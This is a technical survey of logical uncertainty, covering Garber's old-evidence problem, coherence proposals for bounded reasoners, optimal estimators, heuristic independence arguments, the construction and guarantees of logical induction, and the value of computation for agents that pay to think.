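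Garber's own proposal came out of a puzzle about evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If $e$ is the anomaly and the agent already knows it, then $P(e)=1$, and for any theory $h$

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h \wedge e)}{P(e)} = P(h).$$

So the anomaly could not have raised Einstein's confidence. Garber argues that Einstein instead learned that the theory entails the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as the theory was written down, and so could not have learned it later.

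Garber therefore treats the sentence "$h$ entails $e$", written $h \vdash e$, as an unanalysed unit that can have any probability. This relaxes the law that true statements of entailment have probability 1. To give the symbol some of its usual meaning, he adds the constraint

$$P(h \wedge e \wedge (h \vdash e)) = P(h \wedge (h \vdash e)),$$

so that an agent sure of a theory and of the entailment is also sure of the conclusion. Learning an entailment then works like learning any other fact. Suppose a physicist gives the theory probability 0.1, and thinks the entailment has probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 overall. On discovering the entailment, the physicist's probability for the theory rises to $0.1 \times 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.2$.

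The increase depends entirely on the physicist having thought the entailment more likely if the theory was true, which Garber's constraint does not require. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* argues that no approach of this kind can solve the puzzle about old evidence, and that classical Bayesian theory can deal with it directly. Eells's objection matters more for bounded reasoners. Garber's agent works in a limited language suited to its current problem, but it must still be certain of every tautology in that language. With 100 basic sentences, a truth table has $2^{100}$ rows, and some of the tautologies are far too complicated for any person to recognise.

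In 2004 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed limiting the deductions as well. An agent's probabilities are relative to a limited set of sentences and must respect only proofs whose every line is in that set. The law that a conclusion is at least as probable as its premise therefore applies only to those proofs. An agent whose set leaves out the multiplication that gives $2^{67}-1$ can assign probability 0.6 to the claim that the number is composite without breaking any rule that applies to it. If the agent adds those lines to its set, it must raise the probability to 1.

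Gaifman discusses probabilistic tests for primes, which show what such probabilities are good for. Take an odd number close to $10^{100}$. About 1 in 115 odd numbers of that size is prime, so an agent that knows nothing else about the number might start at 0.0087. It then picks a number at random and uses it in a short calculation that every prime passes and that any composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible choices. If the number passes ten times with independent choices, the odds become

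$$\frac{0.0087}{0.9913} \times 4^{10} \approx 9{,}200$$

to 1 in favour of its being prime, or better. The agent has good reason for its confidence, although it has no proof. The coin-tossing in the test is real, but the starting figure of 0.0087 comes from treating the number as a typical member of a class, and Gaifman's consistency conditions do not tell the agent which class to use.

### Agents that can reason a little

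Skipper and Bjerring want to describe agents that are competent without being omniscient. They let the agent consider impossible worlds of any kind, which removes every guarantee about its present beliefs. They then describe how those beliefs can change in at most $n$ steps of reasoning, where each step applies one rule from a fixed list. For example, if the only rule lets the agent infer either part of a conjunction, the agent needs one step to get from "$A$ and $B$" to $A$, and two steps to get from "($A$ and $B$) and ($A$ and $B$)" to $A$.

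Suppose an agent considers two impossible worlds, which are lists of sentences. One contains "it is raining" and has probability 0.7, and the other contains "it is not raining" and has probability 0.3. Neither contains "it is raining or snowing", so the agent gives that sentence probability 0, though probability theory requires at least 0.7. The agent then infers "it is raining or snowing" from "it is raining" in one step, which adds the new sentence to the first list. That list keeps its probability of 0.7, so the agent now gives the new sentence probability 0.7.

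Skipper and Bjerring prove that if $B$ follows from $A$ within $n$ steps, and the agent's probability for $A$ is $x$, then some line of reasoning of at most $n$ steps leaves it with a probability of at least $x$ for $B$. They also prove that if a tautology has a proof of at most $n$ steps, the agent can become certain of it within $n$ steps. These results replace the two laws that cause omniscience with claims about the probabilities the agent could reach by reasoning. The framework must also redefine conditional probability, because an impossible world can contain $A$ and $B$ without containing "$A$ and $B$". The probability of $A$ given $B$ becomes the share of the $B$-worlds that also contain $A$, and Bayes' rule still holds under this definition.

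Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the framework describes which inferences an agent can make but not which ones it should make. The theory has an operator for what holds after every line of reasoning of up to $n$ steps, but doing nothing counts as one of those lines, so the operator describes only what the agent already believes. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent that drew every inference within its reach would fill its mind with trivialities. A theory of evidence does not require people to collect every fact they could, and they do not see why a theory of inference should be different.

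The reply is fair, but it leaves the original question open. Someone who has to price a ticket on $2^{67}-1$ today, and cannot factor the number, cannot use the framework to decide whether $60 is a better price than $10.

Richard Pettigrew returned to Hacking's idea in 2021 and added an account of learning. An agent's probabilities must be a weighted average over the worlds that are personally possible for it, some of which may be logically impossible. If $2^{67}-1$ is composite in worlds with total weight 0.6 and prime in the rest, the agent's probability that it is composite is 0.6. When the agent learns that it is composite, the agent discards the worlds where the number is prime, and the probability rises to 1. Pettigrew compares failing to work out a consequence with failing to gather evidence, which can be rational if the investigation would take more effort than it seemed likely to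 be worth. He still thinks an ideal agent with no limits on computation or storage should be logically omniscient.

Eells's objection also applies to this account. The weighted average constrains the agent only as much as its list of personally possible worlds does, and an agent that has noticed very little has a very long list, so the constraint on it is weak. Pettigrew can reply that the agent should have looked further, but whether it should have depends on what it should have expected to gain, and a limited agent has to estimate that too.

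### Scoring a method over many questions

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, evaluates an agent's beliefs by how accurate they are for the computation used, whereas the proposals so far were based on whether the beliefs are coherent with one another. A standard measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. On a single mathematical question, a program with the right answer written into it instantly gets the best possible score. MacFie therefore concludes that we can judge a method only over a whole class of questions, much as Aaronson does for knowledge.

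Suppose a program is asked for the probability that an odd number near $10^{100}$ is prime. If it always answers one half, it scores 0.25. If it always answers 0.0087, its average score is about 0.0086, which is far better, even though it never looks at the number. But the average depends on how the questions are chosen. An opponent who knew that the program always answered 0.0087 would give it only primes, and it would score about 0.98 on each. MacFie points out that in the worst case, a program can do no better than always answering one half unless it can solve the problem exactly. He therefore compares programs by their average score over a fixed distribution of questions.

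The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed this idea into a theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and choose a distribution over questions for each size $k$. A polynomial-time program $P$ is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

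where $\varepsilon(k)$ is an error that shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The program that answers 0.0087 is not optimal for primes, because since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time method that decides whether a number is prime. But consider a code that hides a bit so well that no efficient program can guess it better than a coin toss. Always answering one half is then optimal, even though the public information determines the bit. This gives a precise sense in which one half can be the right probability for a settled fact, which is what the bet on the distant digit of pi seemed to call for.

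Kosoy's estimators also obey versions of the laws of probability. For example, adding the outputs of optimal estimators for two quantities gives an optimal estimate of their sum, up to a small error. This does not require the agent to be certain of every theorem. However, the result concerns averages over questions of growing size and does not guarantee anything definite about a single question of fixed size. It also depends on the distribution, which someone has to choose. MacFie finds a similar subjectivity in the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction that papers around 2100 might report a conjecture as true with probability above 0.99999. That figure would depend on the class of problems to which the conjecture was assigned.

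### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity before anyone can prove anything about it, by assuming that its parts are unrelated. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, set out in 2022 to make this practice formal. The basic move is to estimate the average of a product as the product of the averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

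until some argument shows that $X$ and $Y$ are related. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a collection of arguments, and return a best guess that further arguments could change.

A reasoner can estimate how many primes lie between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 without testing each number. By the prime number theorem, about one in $\ln N$ numbers near $N$ is prime. Here $\ln N \approx 13.8$, so the expected count is $1000/13.8 \approx 72$. If we also treat whether each number is prime as independent of the others, the standard deviation is about 8. The true count is 75.

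A reasoner can estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, by first assuming that whether $n$ is prime is independent of whether $n+2$ is. The chance that both are prime is then about $1/(\ln n)^2$, and adding this up over $n$ gives 6,247 pairs. The reasoner can then correct this estimate for divisibility by each prime. If $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, so the chance that both are odd is twice what independence implies, and the estimate doubles to 12,494. Independence also implies that neither number is divisible by 3 with probability $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$. The actual probability is $\tfrac13$, because $n$ must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, so multiplying by $\tfrac34$ corrects the estimate to about 9,370. The same correction for 5 gives about 8,785, and continuing through all the primes gives 8,248. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

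The first correction was valid, but it made the estimate worse, and someone who wanted a high figure could have stopped there. An estimator therefore needs protection against true arguments selected to favor one answer. Christiano and colleagues could not find an estimator with all the properties they wanted. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept good uses of the independence assumption without also accepting spurious ones.

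Independence can also fail completely, as it does for positive whole-number solutions of $a^3+b^3=c^3$. For $a$ and $b$ between $N$ and $2N$ there are about $N^2$ pairs, and a number as large as $a^3+b^3$ is a cube with a chance of roughly $1/N^2$. Each doubling of $N$ should therefore add about the same expected number of solutions, so the expected total is infinite. There are no solutions, because of an algebraic structure that the estimate leaves out.

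Where nobody knows of any such structure, the method can at least answer questions that otherwise look hopeless. MacFie recounts an example from Gödel, who considered the claim that for each $n$ there is a nonzero digit between the $n$th and $n^2$th decimal digits of pi. Gödel said that the claim's probability approaches 1 as one checks larger and larger $n$, and the logician George Boolos wondered how far one would have to check before it passed 0.999. Suppose we treat the unchecked digits as independent and equally likely to take each value. The claim only makes sense from $n=2$, where the single digit in between is a 1. For $n=3$ there are five digits in between, which are all 0 with probability $10^{-5}$, and for $n=4$ there are eleven, so the probability that they are all 0 is much smaller. Checking $n=2$ therefore already puts the claim's probability at about 0.99999. This gives Boolos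 a definite answer, though it is only as reliable as the assumption about the unchecked digits.

### The limits on computable probabilities

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program can avoid these compromises and give every sentence of arithmetic a coherent probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that were accessible, so that it could serve as the design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, and the second to require, ideally, probabilities that a program can compute to any accuracy.

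In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a framework that assigns probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. The probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities, and the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that one of the first $n$ numbers has it. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, another formula could pick out the sentences of arithmetic with probability 1, which are exactly the truths of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

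Replacing truth with provability in PA does not help if the condition about limits remains. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, PA can prove each instance by calculation, so the first $n$ instances together have probability 1 for every $n$. Under the condition about limits, the whole conjecture then has probability 1, whether or not PA can prove it. Mercier and colleagues repeat this kind of argument for more complicated sentences to show that every sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

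They then drop the condition and keep only two requirements. Everything PA proves has probability 1, and probabilities add when PA proves that two sentences exclude each other. Some limit-computable probabilities satisfy both. One way to build them is to start a list with the theorems of PA and go through the other sentences in order, adding each one unless its negation already follows from the list. This produces a complete, consistent list, and each sentence gets probability 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it isn't. An agent with only these extreme probabilities could never learn anything, but a weighted mixture of several such lists allows ordinary Bayesian learning.

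Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability far too weak for practical use, because one can never tell how far off the program's current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Large-sample statistics also relies on results about the limit, but scientists who use it usually know something about how fast the estimates converge.

They also prove that nothing better is possible under these two requirements. If a program could compute such a probability function to any accuracy, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping a list of accepted sentences whose joint probability is above zero. For each new sentence $\varphi$, the probability of the list together with $\varphi$ and the probability of the list together with $\neg\varphi$ add up to the probability of the list, so at least one of the two is above zero. The program could compute both with increasing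 accuracy until one is clearly positive, then accept the corresponding sentence. It would then decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting PA. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out, so no program can compute such a function. The same argument excludes functions that a program can only approach steadily from below or from above.

The result covers any program that assigns coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic, however long it spends on each one. It does not cover Kosoy's estimators or MacFie's scores, which are not required to be coherent over all of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent can conclude $B$ once it has learned $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$, which is close to Garber's constraint. Another option is to let a program be incoherent at every finite time and require coherence only in the limit, as logical induction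 does.

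## How does logical induction work, and what does it guarantee?

A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. The probabilities may be incoherent on any given day. The requirement is that no efficiently computable strategy for betting at the odds they imply can win an unlimited amount of money. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved that such a program exists and that many properties one would want in a reasoner under logical uncertainty follow from this one requirement.

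### The market and the traders

The construction starts with a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on day $n$ and never removes a sentence later. For example, $D_n$ might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof has a billion characters appears only on day one billion. A logical inductor is supposed to give such theorems a high probability long before then.

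The reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is again a price, here for a share worth $1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Anyone can buy shares from the reasoner or sell them to it at that price. The sequence of all these prices is called a market.

A trader is a strategy for betting against the market. On day $n$ it issues an order, a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell given the prices through day $n$. The order must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the number of shares only slightly. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

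Traders can make money without any information about whether a sentence is true. Suppose a share of $\varphi$ costs 40 cents and a share of $\neg\neg\varphi$ costs 60 cents. A trader that buys 0.2 shares of $\varphi$ and sells 0.2 shares of $\neg\neg\varphi$ pays 8 cents and receives 12. The two holdings cancel out whether $\varphi$ is true or false, so the trader keeps 4 cents.

Most holdings are harder to value, because on day $n$ the truth of many sentences is still open. The definition therefore uses their value in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and 10 shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", at least one of these sentences is true in every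 plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if PA proves neither sentence.

Let $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ be the cash and shares that a trader gains or gives up on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a holding in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader's possible net worths, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, form the set

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}.$$

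A trader exploits the market if there is a fixed limit on what it risks losing but no limit on what it may win. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A computable market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

This criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books that supports ordinary coherence. A single certain loss, like the one on the ticket for "$2^{67}-1$ is composite", does not violate it. A violation requires an efficient strategy that keeps finding such bets forever. The criterion also avoids the weakness that Eells saw in Hacking's proposal, which excused every mistake the agent had failed to notice. A logical inductor cannot keep repeating a mistake that some efficient program could profit from, even if the inductor has not detected it.

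### One trader's accounts

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". PA can prove each $\varphi_n$ by running the program on $n$. Suppose this proof arrives on day $10n$, while writing down $\varphi_n$ takes almost no time.

Suppose the market always prices $\varphi_n$ at 0.5 on day $n$. A trader buys one share of $\varphi_1$ on day 1, waits for its proof, then buys one share of the current $\varphi_n$ and repeats the process.

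| Day | Purchase | Cash | Shares already proved | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\varphi_1$ | −$0.50 | 0 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10 | $\varphi_{10}$ | −$1.00 | 1 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $\varphi_{100}$ | −$1.50 | 2 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | $\varphi_{1000}$ | −$2.00 | 3 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The trader is never down more than 50 cents in any plausible world, and each proof adds 50 cents to its worth. Its winnings have no upper limit, so it exploits the market. A market with these prices is therefore not a logical inductor.

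Waiting for each proof keeps the trader's possible losses bounded. A trader that bought a share every day would have spent $500 by day 1,000, when the process would have proved only the first 100 of the sentences it bet on. In the worst plausible world the other 900 are false, which leaves the trader $400 down. Its possible losses would keep growing without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market even though every bet was good.

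The same argument works at any price that stays clearly below $1. If the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ fell below 0.99 infinitely often, a similar trader could buy at those moments and earn at least a cent each time, without limit. In a logical inductor this can therefore happen only finitely often. Since the same is true for 0.999 and every other price below 1,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

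The argument holds however long the proofs take. If the proof of $\varphi_n$ arrived on day $2^n$ instead of day $10n$, the trader would wait longer between purchases but still make unlimited profits. The prices must still be right by day $n$, so they get further ahead of the proofs as $n$ grows.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, even though there are infinitely many traders and each can react to the prices. The algorithm combines the traders into one and then sets prices for that one.

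The algorithm first lists the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, it runs each trader's program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows, and if this does not produce a valid order, the trader does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere in the list. Trader number $k$ starts trading on day $k$, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.

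The second step gives each trader a budget. For each whole number $b$, the algorithm makes a version of the trader that can never be more than $b$ dollars down in any plausible world. The algorithm scales down any order that could break this limit, and it stops any trader whose own trades have already reached the limit. Proofs affect prices through these budgets. When the deductive process proves a sentence, worlds where the sentence is false are no longer plausible, so traders that bought the sentence can place larger bets, while those that sold it have less left to bet with.

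The third step adds up all the orders, giving the version of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The combined trader can lose at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars, however badly its members do. But if any member wins without limit, so does the combined trader. For example, the version of trader 3 with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/16. If it wins $1,600, the combined trader is at least $98 up, since the other members cannot cost it more than $2.

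The last step is to find the day's prices. Suppose for simplicity that there is one sentence and two traders. At price $p$, the first orders $0.9-p$ shares and has a weight of 1/4, and the second orders $0.3-p$ shares and has a weight of 1/8. A negative order is a sale. Their orders cancel when

$$\tfrac14(0.9-p)+\tfrac18(0.3-p)=0,$$

which gives $p=0.7$. At that price the first trader's weighted order is to buy 0.05 shares and the second's is to sell 0.05 shares, so the combined trader does nothing and cannot gain.

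With many sentences, the algorithm uses a rule that raises the price of anything the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. A computer may not be able to find these prices exactly, but it can search through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. The combined trader's total gain then stays below $1, so neither it nor any of its members can exploit the market.

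### What the prices learn

Most of the theorems' proofs show that an efficient trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property. The first theorem is that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making more than 20 cents each time.

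The second theorem is that the limiting prices are coherent. The prices of PA's theorems go to 1, the prices of sentences that PA refutes go to 0, and the limiting probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. This is compatible with the result of Mercier and colleagues that no program can compute coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic, because the program computes each day's prices, not their limits.

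The price of a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares pay out. If PA is consistent, it cannot settle the sentence "PA is consistent", so the limiting probability of that sentence is neither 0 nor 1. For every $n$, the price of "PA has no contradiction with a proof of $n$ symbols or fewer" goes to 1, but the price of the claim about all $n$ does not, so the condition on limits that Gaifman and Snir imposed fails.

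Good behaviour in the limit is easy to achieve. A program could keep every sentence at 0 until the deductive process proves it, then move it to 1. Every theorem would end up at 1, but the program would never give a theorem a high probability before it was proved. The theorem illustrated by the slow program is much stronger, because it covers every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out, however long their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could check it.

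The halting problem is a good test of this theorem. If an efficient program lists other programs that all halt, a logical inductor's day-$n$ probability that the $n$th one halts goes to 1 as $n$ grows. If the listed programs never halt, PA may be unable to prove it, so the inductor may never become certain that they run forever. But for any computable function $f$, its day-$n$ probability that the $n$th program halts within $f(n)$ steps goes to 0. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because the theorem doesn't give a day after which the probabilities are reliable.

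A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before it learns which are true. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, exactly one of the three sentences stating its possible outputs on each input is true. The prices of these sentences on day $n$ must therefore add up to nearly 1 when $n$ is large, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each. So the inductor becomes approximately coherent about any relationship of this kind that an efficient program can list, though it may still be unable to predict the output.

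Some sequences of sentences have no pattern to find. Let $A(n)$ be the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that $A(4)$ is far larger than $10^{10^{100}}$, and consider the sentences "the digit of pi in position $A(n)$ is a 7". These are easy to write down but infeasible to check. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if about 10% of its sentences are true in the long run, and no efficient rule for selecting among them, even one that uses the market's prices, gives a different frequency. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ then converges to 0.1. If it stayed at 0.05, a trader could buy shares for 5 cents that pay 10 cents on average.

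This supports the natural answer to the bet on a distant digit of pi. If no efficient method can distinguish the parities of the digits at a rapidly growing series of positions from coin tosses, a logical inductor's probability that those digits are even approaches one half. As with Kosoy's estimators, the result applies to a sequence rather than to any single digit. The positions must grow quickly because a trader has enough time on day $n$ to calculate the $n$th digit of pi. For the sequence "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7", the prices must therefore approach the correct answers rather than 10%.

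Calibration is harder to guarantee. Take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that PA can settle, and look at the days when the price is between 0.75 and 0.85. If there are infinitely many such days, and the proportion of true sentences on those days settles down, it settles between 75% and 85%. (The exact theorem counts days near the edges of the range only in part.)

The proportion of true sentences need not converge. Suppose one unpredictable digit of pi decides the truth of the first sentence, another decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. If the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next block of 10,000 is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. A reasoner that assigns every sentence a probability of one half will look badly calibrated at the end of each block, although it could not have done better. Garrabrant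 and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices still converge to one half here if the digits are unpredictable. But they can guarantee only that the average price comes back close to the proportion of true sentences infinitely often.

A logical inductor can also learn about the physical world if we add symbols to the language for a series of observations, each either 0 or 1, that the axioms don't constrain. The limiting probability of any finite series of observations is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's theory gives it, so simple patterns keep a substantial probability. Conditioning all the prices on a new axiom that is consistent with the old ones also produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

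### A sentence about its own price

PA can express claims about what programs output, so a logical inductor, which is a program, also sets prices for claims about its own prices. For example, take the sentence "the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between 0.6 and 0.8". If the price is inside this range by a small margin, the inductor gives the sentence a probability close to 1 on day $n$, and if the price is outside by that margin, a probability close to 0. Both the margin and the error in the probability approach 0 as $n$ grows.

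Self-reference of this kind usually brings paradoxes. By a method due to Gödel, one can write a sentence $\chi_n$ for each day that asserts its own price is below one half:

$$\chi_n \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 0.5.$$

The sentence is true if its price is below 0.5 and false otherwise. If the price is 0.4, a trader can buy a share for 40 cents that is worth $1. If the price is 0.6, a trader can sell a worthless share for 60 cents. No price is correct, and a trader that bought below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above would always have a profitable trade to make.

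The continuity rule excludes that trader. A permitted trader might buy one share when the price is 0.49 or less, sell one when it is 0.51 or more, and change its order smoothly in between, so at some intermediate price, here 0.5, it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ converges to 0.5. The price is very slightly below 0.5 on some days, which makes the sentence true, and at or above 0.5 on the others, which makes it false. The proportion of true sentences gets arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often. If the sentence used 0.8 instead of 0.5, the price would converge to 0.8.

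A trader who could read the price exactly would profit every day, since a share priced at 49.99 cents is certain to be worth $1. Excluding such traders may seem only to hide the paradox, but *Logical Induction* argues that some such restriction is unavoidable, because if traders could react to an exact threshold, no price would balance their orders. The restriction is reasonable for a reasoner that has only approximate access to its own state. How a logical inductor should regard its future prices is a separate question, which matters for trust between an agent and its successors.

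### Limits

All these guarantees are about what happens eventually. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones, it would still satisfy the criterion, because the losses on those days are finite. So the criterion implies nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

The algorithm behaves better than that, since it doesn't choose its early prices at random, but its proof allows very large mistakes. Suppose the trader that profits from the slow program is number 20 in the list, so its versions have a total weight of $2^{-20}$. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other members can offset at most $2, so the proof caps the trader's winnings at $3\times2^{20}$, or about $3.1 million. At a profit of 50 cents per purchase, reaching that cap takes more than 6 million purchases. Because each wait is ten times as long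 as the last, the proof does not rule out a price of 0.5 when the trader buys until around day $10^{6{,}000{,}000}$.

A better analysis could improve this figure, but it could not give a general forecast. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a day after which the price would stay above $1-\varepsilon$ if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the prices against the forecasts for smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its limiting price would be below 1, so for some $\varepsilon$ we would eventually find a price at or below $1-\varepsilon$ after the forecast day. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no logical inductor over PA has a program that makes these forecasts.

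The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To set prices for 100 sentences in whole cents, the search might have to try more than $10^{200}$ combinations and check each one against up to $2^{100}$ ways for the sentences to be true or false. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, although the traders it defends against must. A "day" is one step of the algorithm and may last longer than the universe has existed. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can run but which, like many practical methods, combines the advice of many experts and gives more weight to the ones that do well.

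Logical induction is harder to approximate than this comparison suggests. An approximation can't safely save computation by permanently ignoring traders that come late in the list. Their weights are tiny, but their winnings can still grow without limit, so any trader the algorithm leaves out for good may exploit the market. One could weaken the criterion to cover only the finitely many traders below some fixed length, but the guarantee of learning would then cover only the patterns that those traders can exploit.

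The criterion also requires a logical inductor to learn any pattern that some trader has time to calculate. It must learn that every decimal digit of one third is a 3, which a person learns by seeing why. For large $n$, it must also get the $n$th digit of pi right by day $n$. The theory treats the two cases alike, so it explains little about how a limited reasoner generalises from a few examples. It also leaves the order of the traders open. Any order gives a logical inductor, but the order affects the prices on every finite day, much as the choice of a class of questions affects MacFie's scores.

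*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) mentions two further gaps. It is unclear whether logical inductors give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, and whether they make good use of old evidence, which was Garber's problem about Mercury's orbit.

For an agent that has to act, the most serious gap is that the theory provides no way to choose what to think about. The deductive process proves theorems in its own order, and the algorithm sets prices for whatever sentences the traders trade. If the agent has to bet on a particular digit tomorrow, it cannot make the algorithm spend more computation on that digit, or stop when more computation is no longer worthwhile.

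## How should an agent choose when thinking has a cost?

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real people and firms can deliberate only so much before they have to act. He therefore studied bounded rationality, or how agents choose within such limits. In his best-known model, the agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it, as someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the best aspiration level could be calculated for some problems, but that Simon's work did not lead to a general method for designing agents.

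I. J. Good, who had already proposed that probabilities can change through thought alone, distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as though thinking used no resources, while one with type II rationality maximises it "taking into account deliberation costs".

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates the difference with a game. The player sees a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining pays $1. A type I player always works out the answer, while a type II player does so only if the work costs less than the extra dollar, so it answers for small numbers and declines for very large ones. Guessing does not help much, because even a player who is 99.9% sure expects only $0.999 \times 2 - 0.001 \times 1000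 = 0.998$ dollars from answering, slightly less than the dollar for declining.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the type II idea more precise by treating each step of thought as an action. The value of a computation is the expected gain in decision quality from a further step of thinking, less its cost. Suppose an agent's best known move is worth 0.6. It estimates another move at 0.5, and one second of thought will show that this move is really worth 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. If the answer is 0.9, the agent switches, and if it is 0.1, the agent keeps its first move. Thinking therefore leads to an expected value of

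$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75,$$

a gain of 0.15 over moving at once. If the second costs 0.05, the value of the computation is 0.10, so the agent should think.

The gain comes entirely from the chance that the agent will change its mind. If the second of thought could only show that the other move was worth 0.55 or 0.45, the agent would play its first move either way and would lose 0.05 by thinking. The calculation also requires logical uncertainty, because the rules of the game may already determine what the other move is worth. The two equal chances describe what the agent expects its own computation to output. A logically omniscient agent would already know the answer, so it would never gain by thinking.

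*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the general problem as a sequence of choices about what to think, and represents the agent's situation by its current beliefs. At each point, the agent can run a computation, which changes its beliefs at a cost, or stop and take the action that looks best. The value of a computation includes the value of continuing optimally afterwards, and the agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

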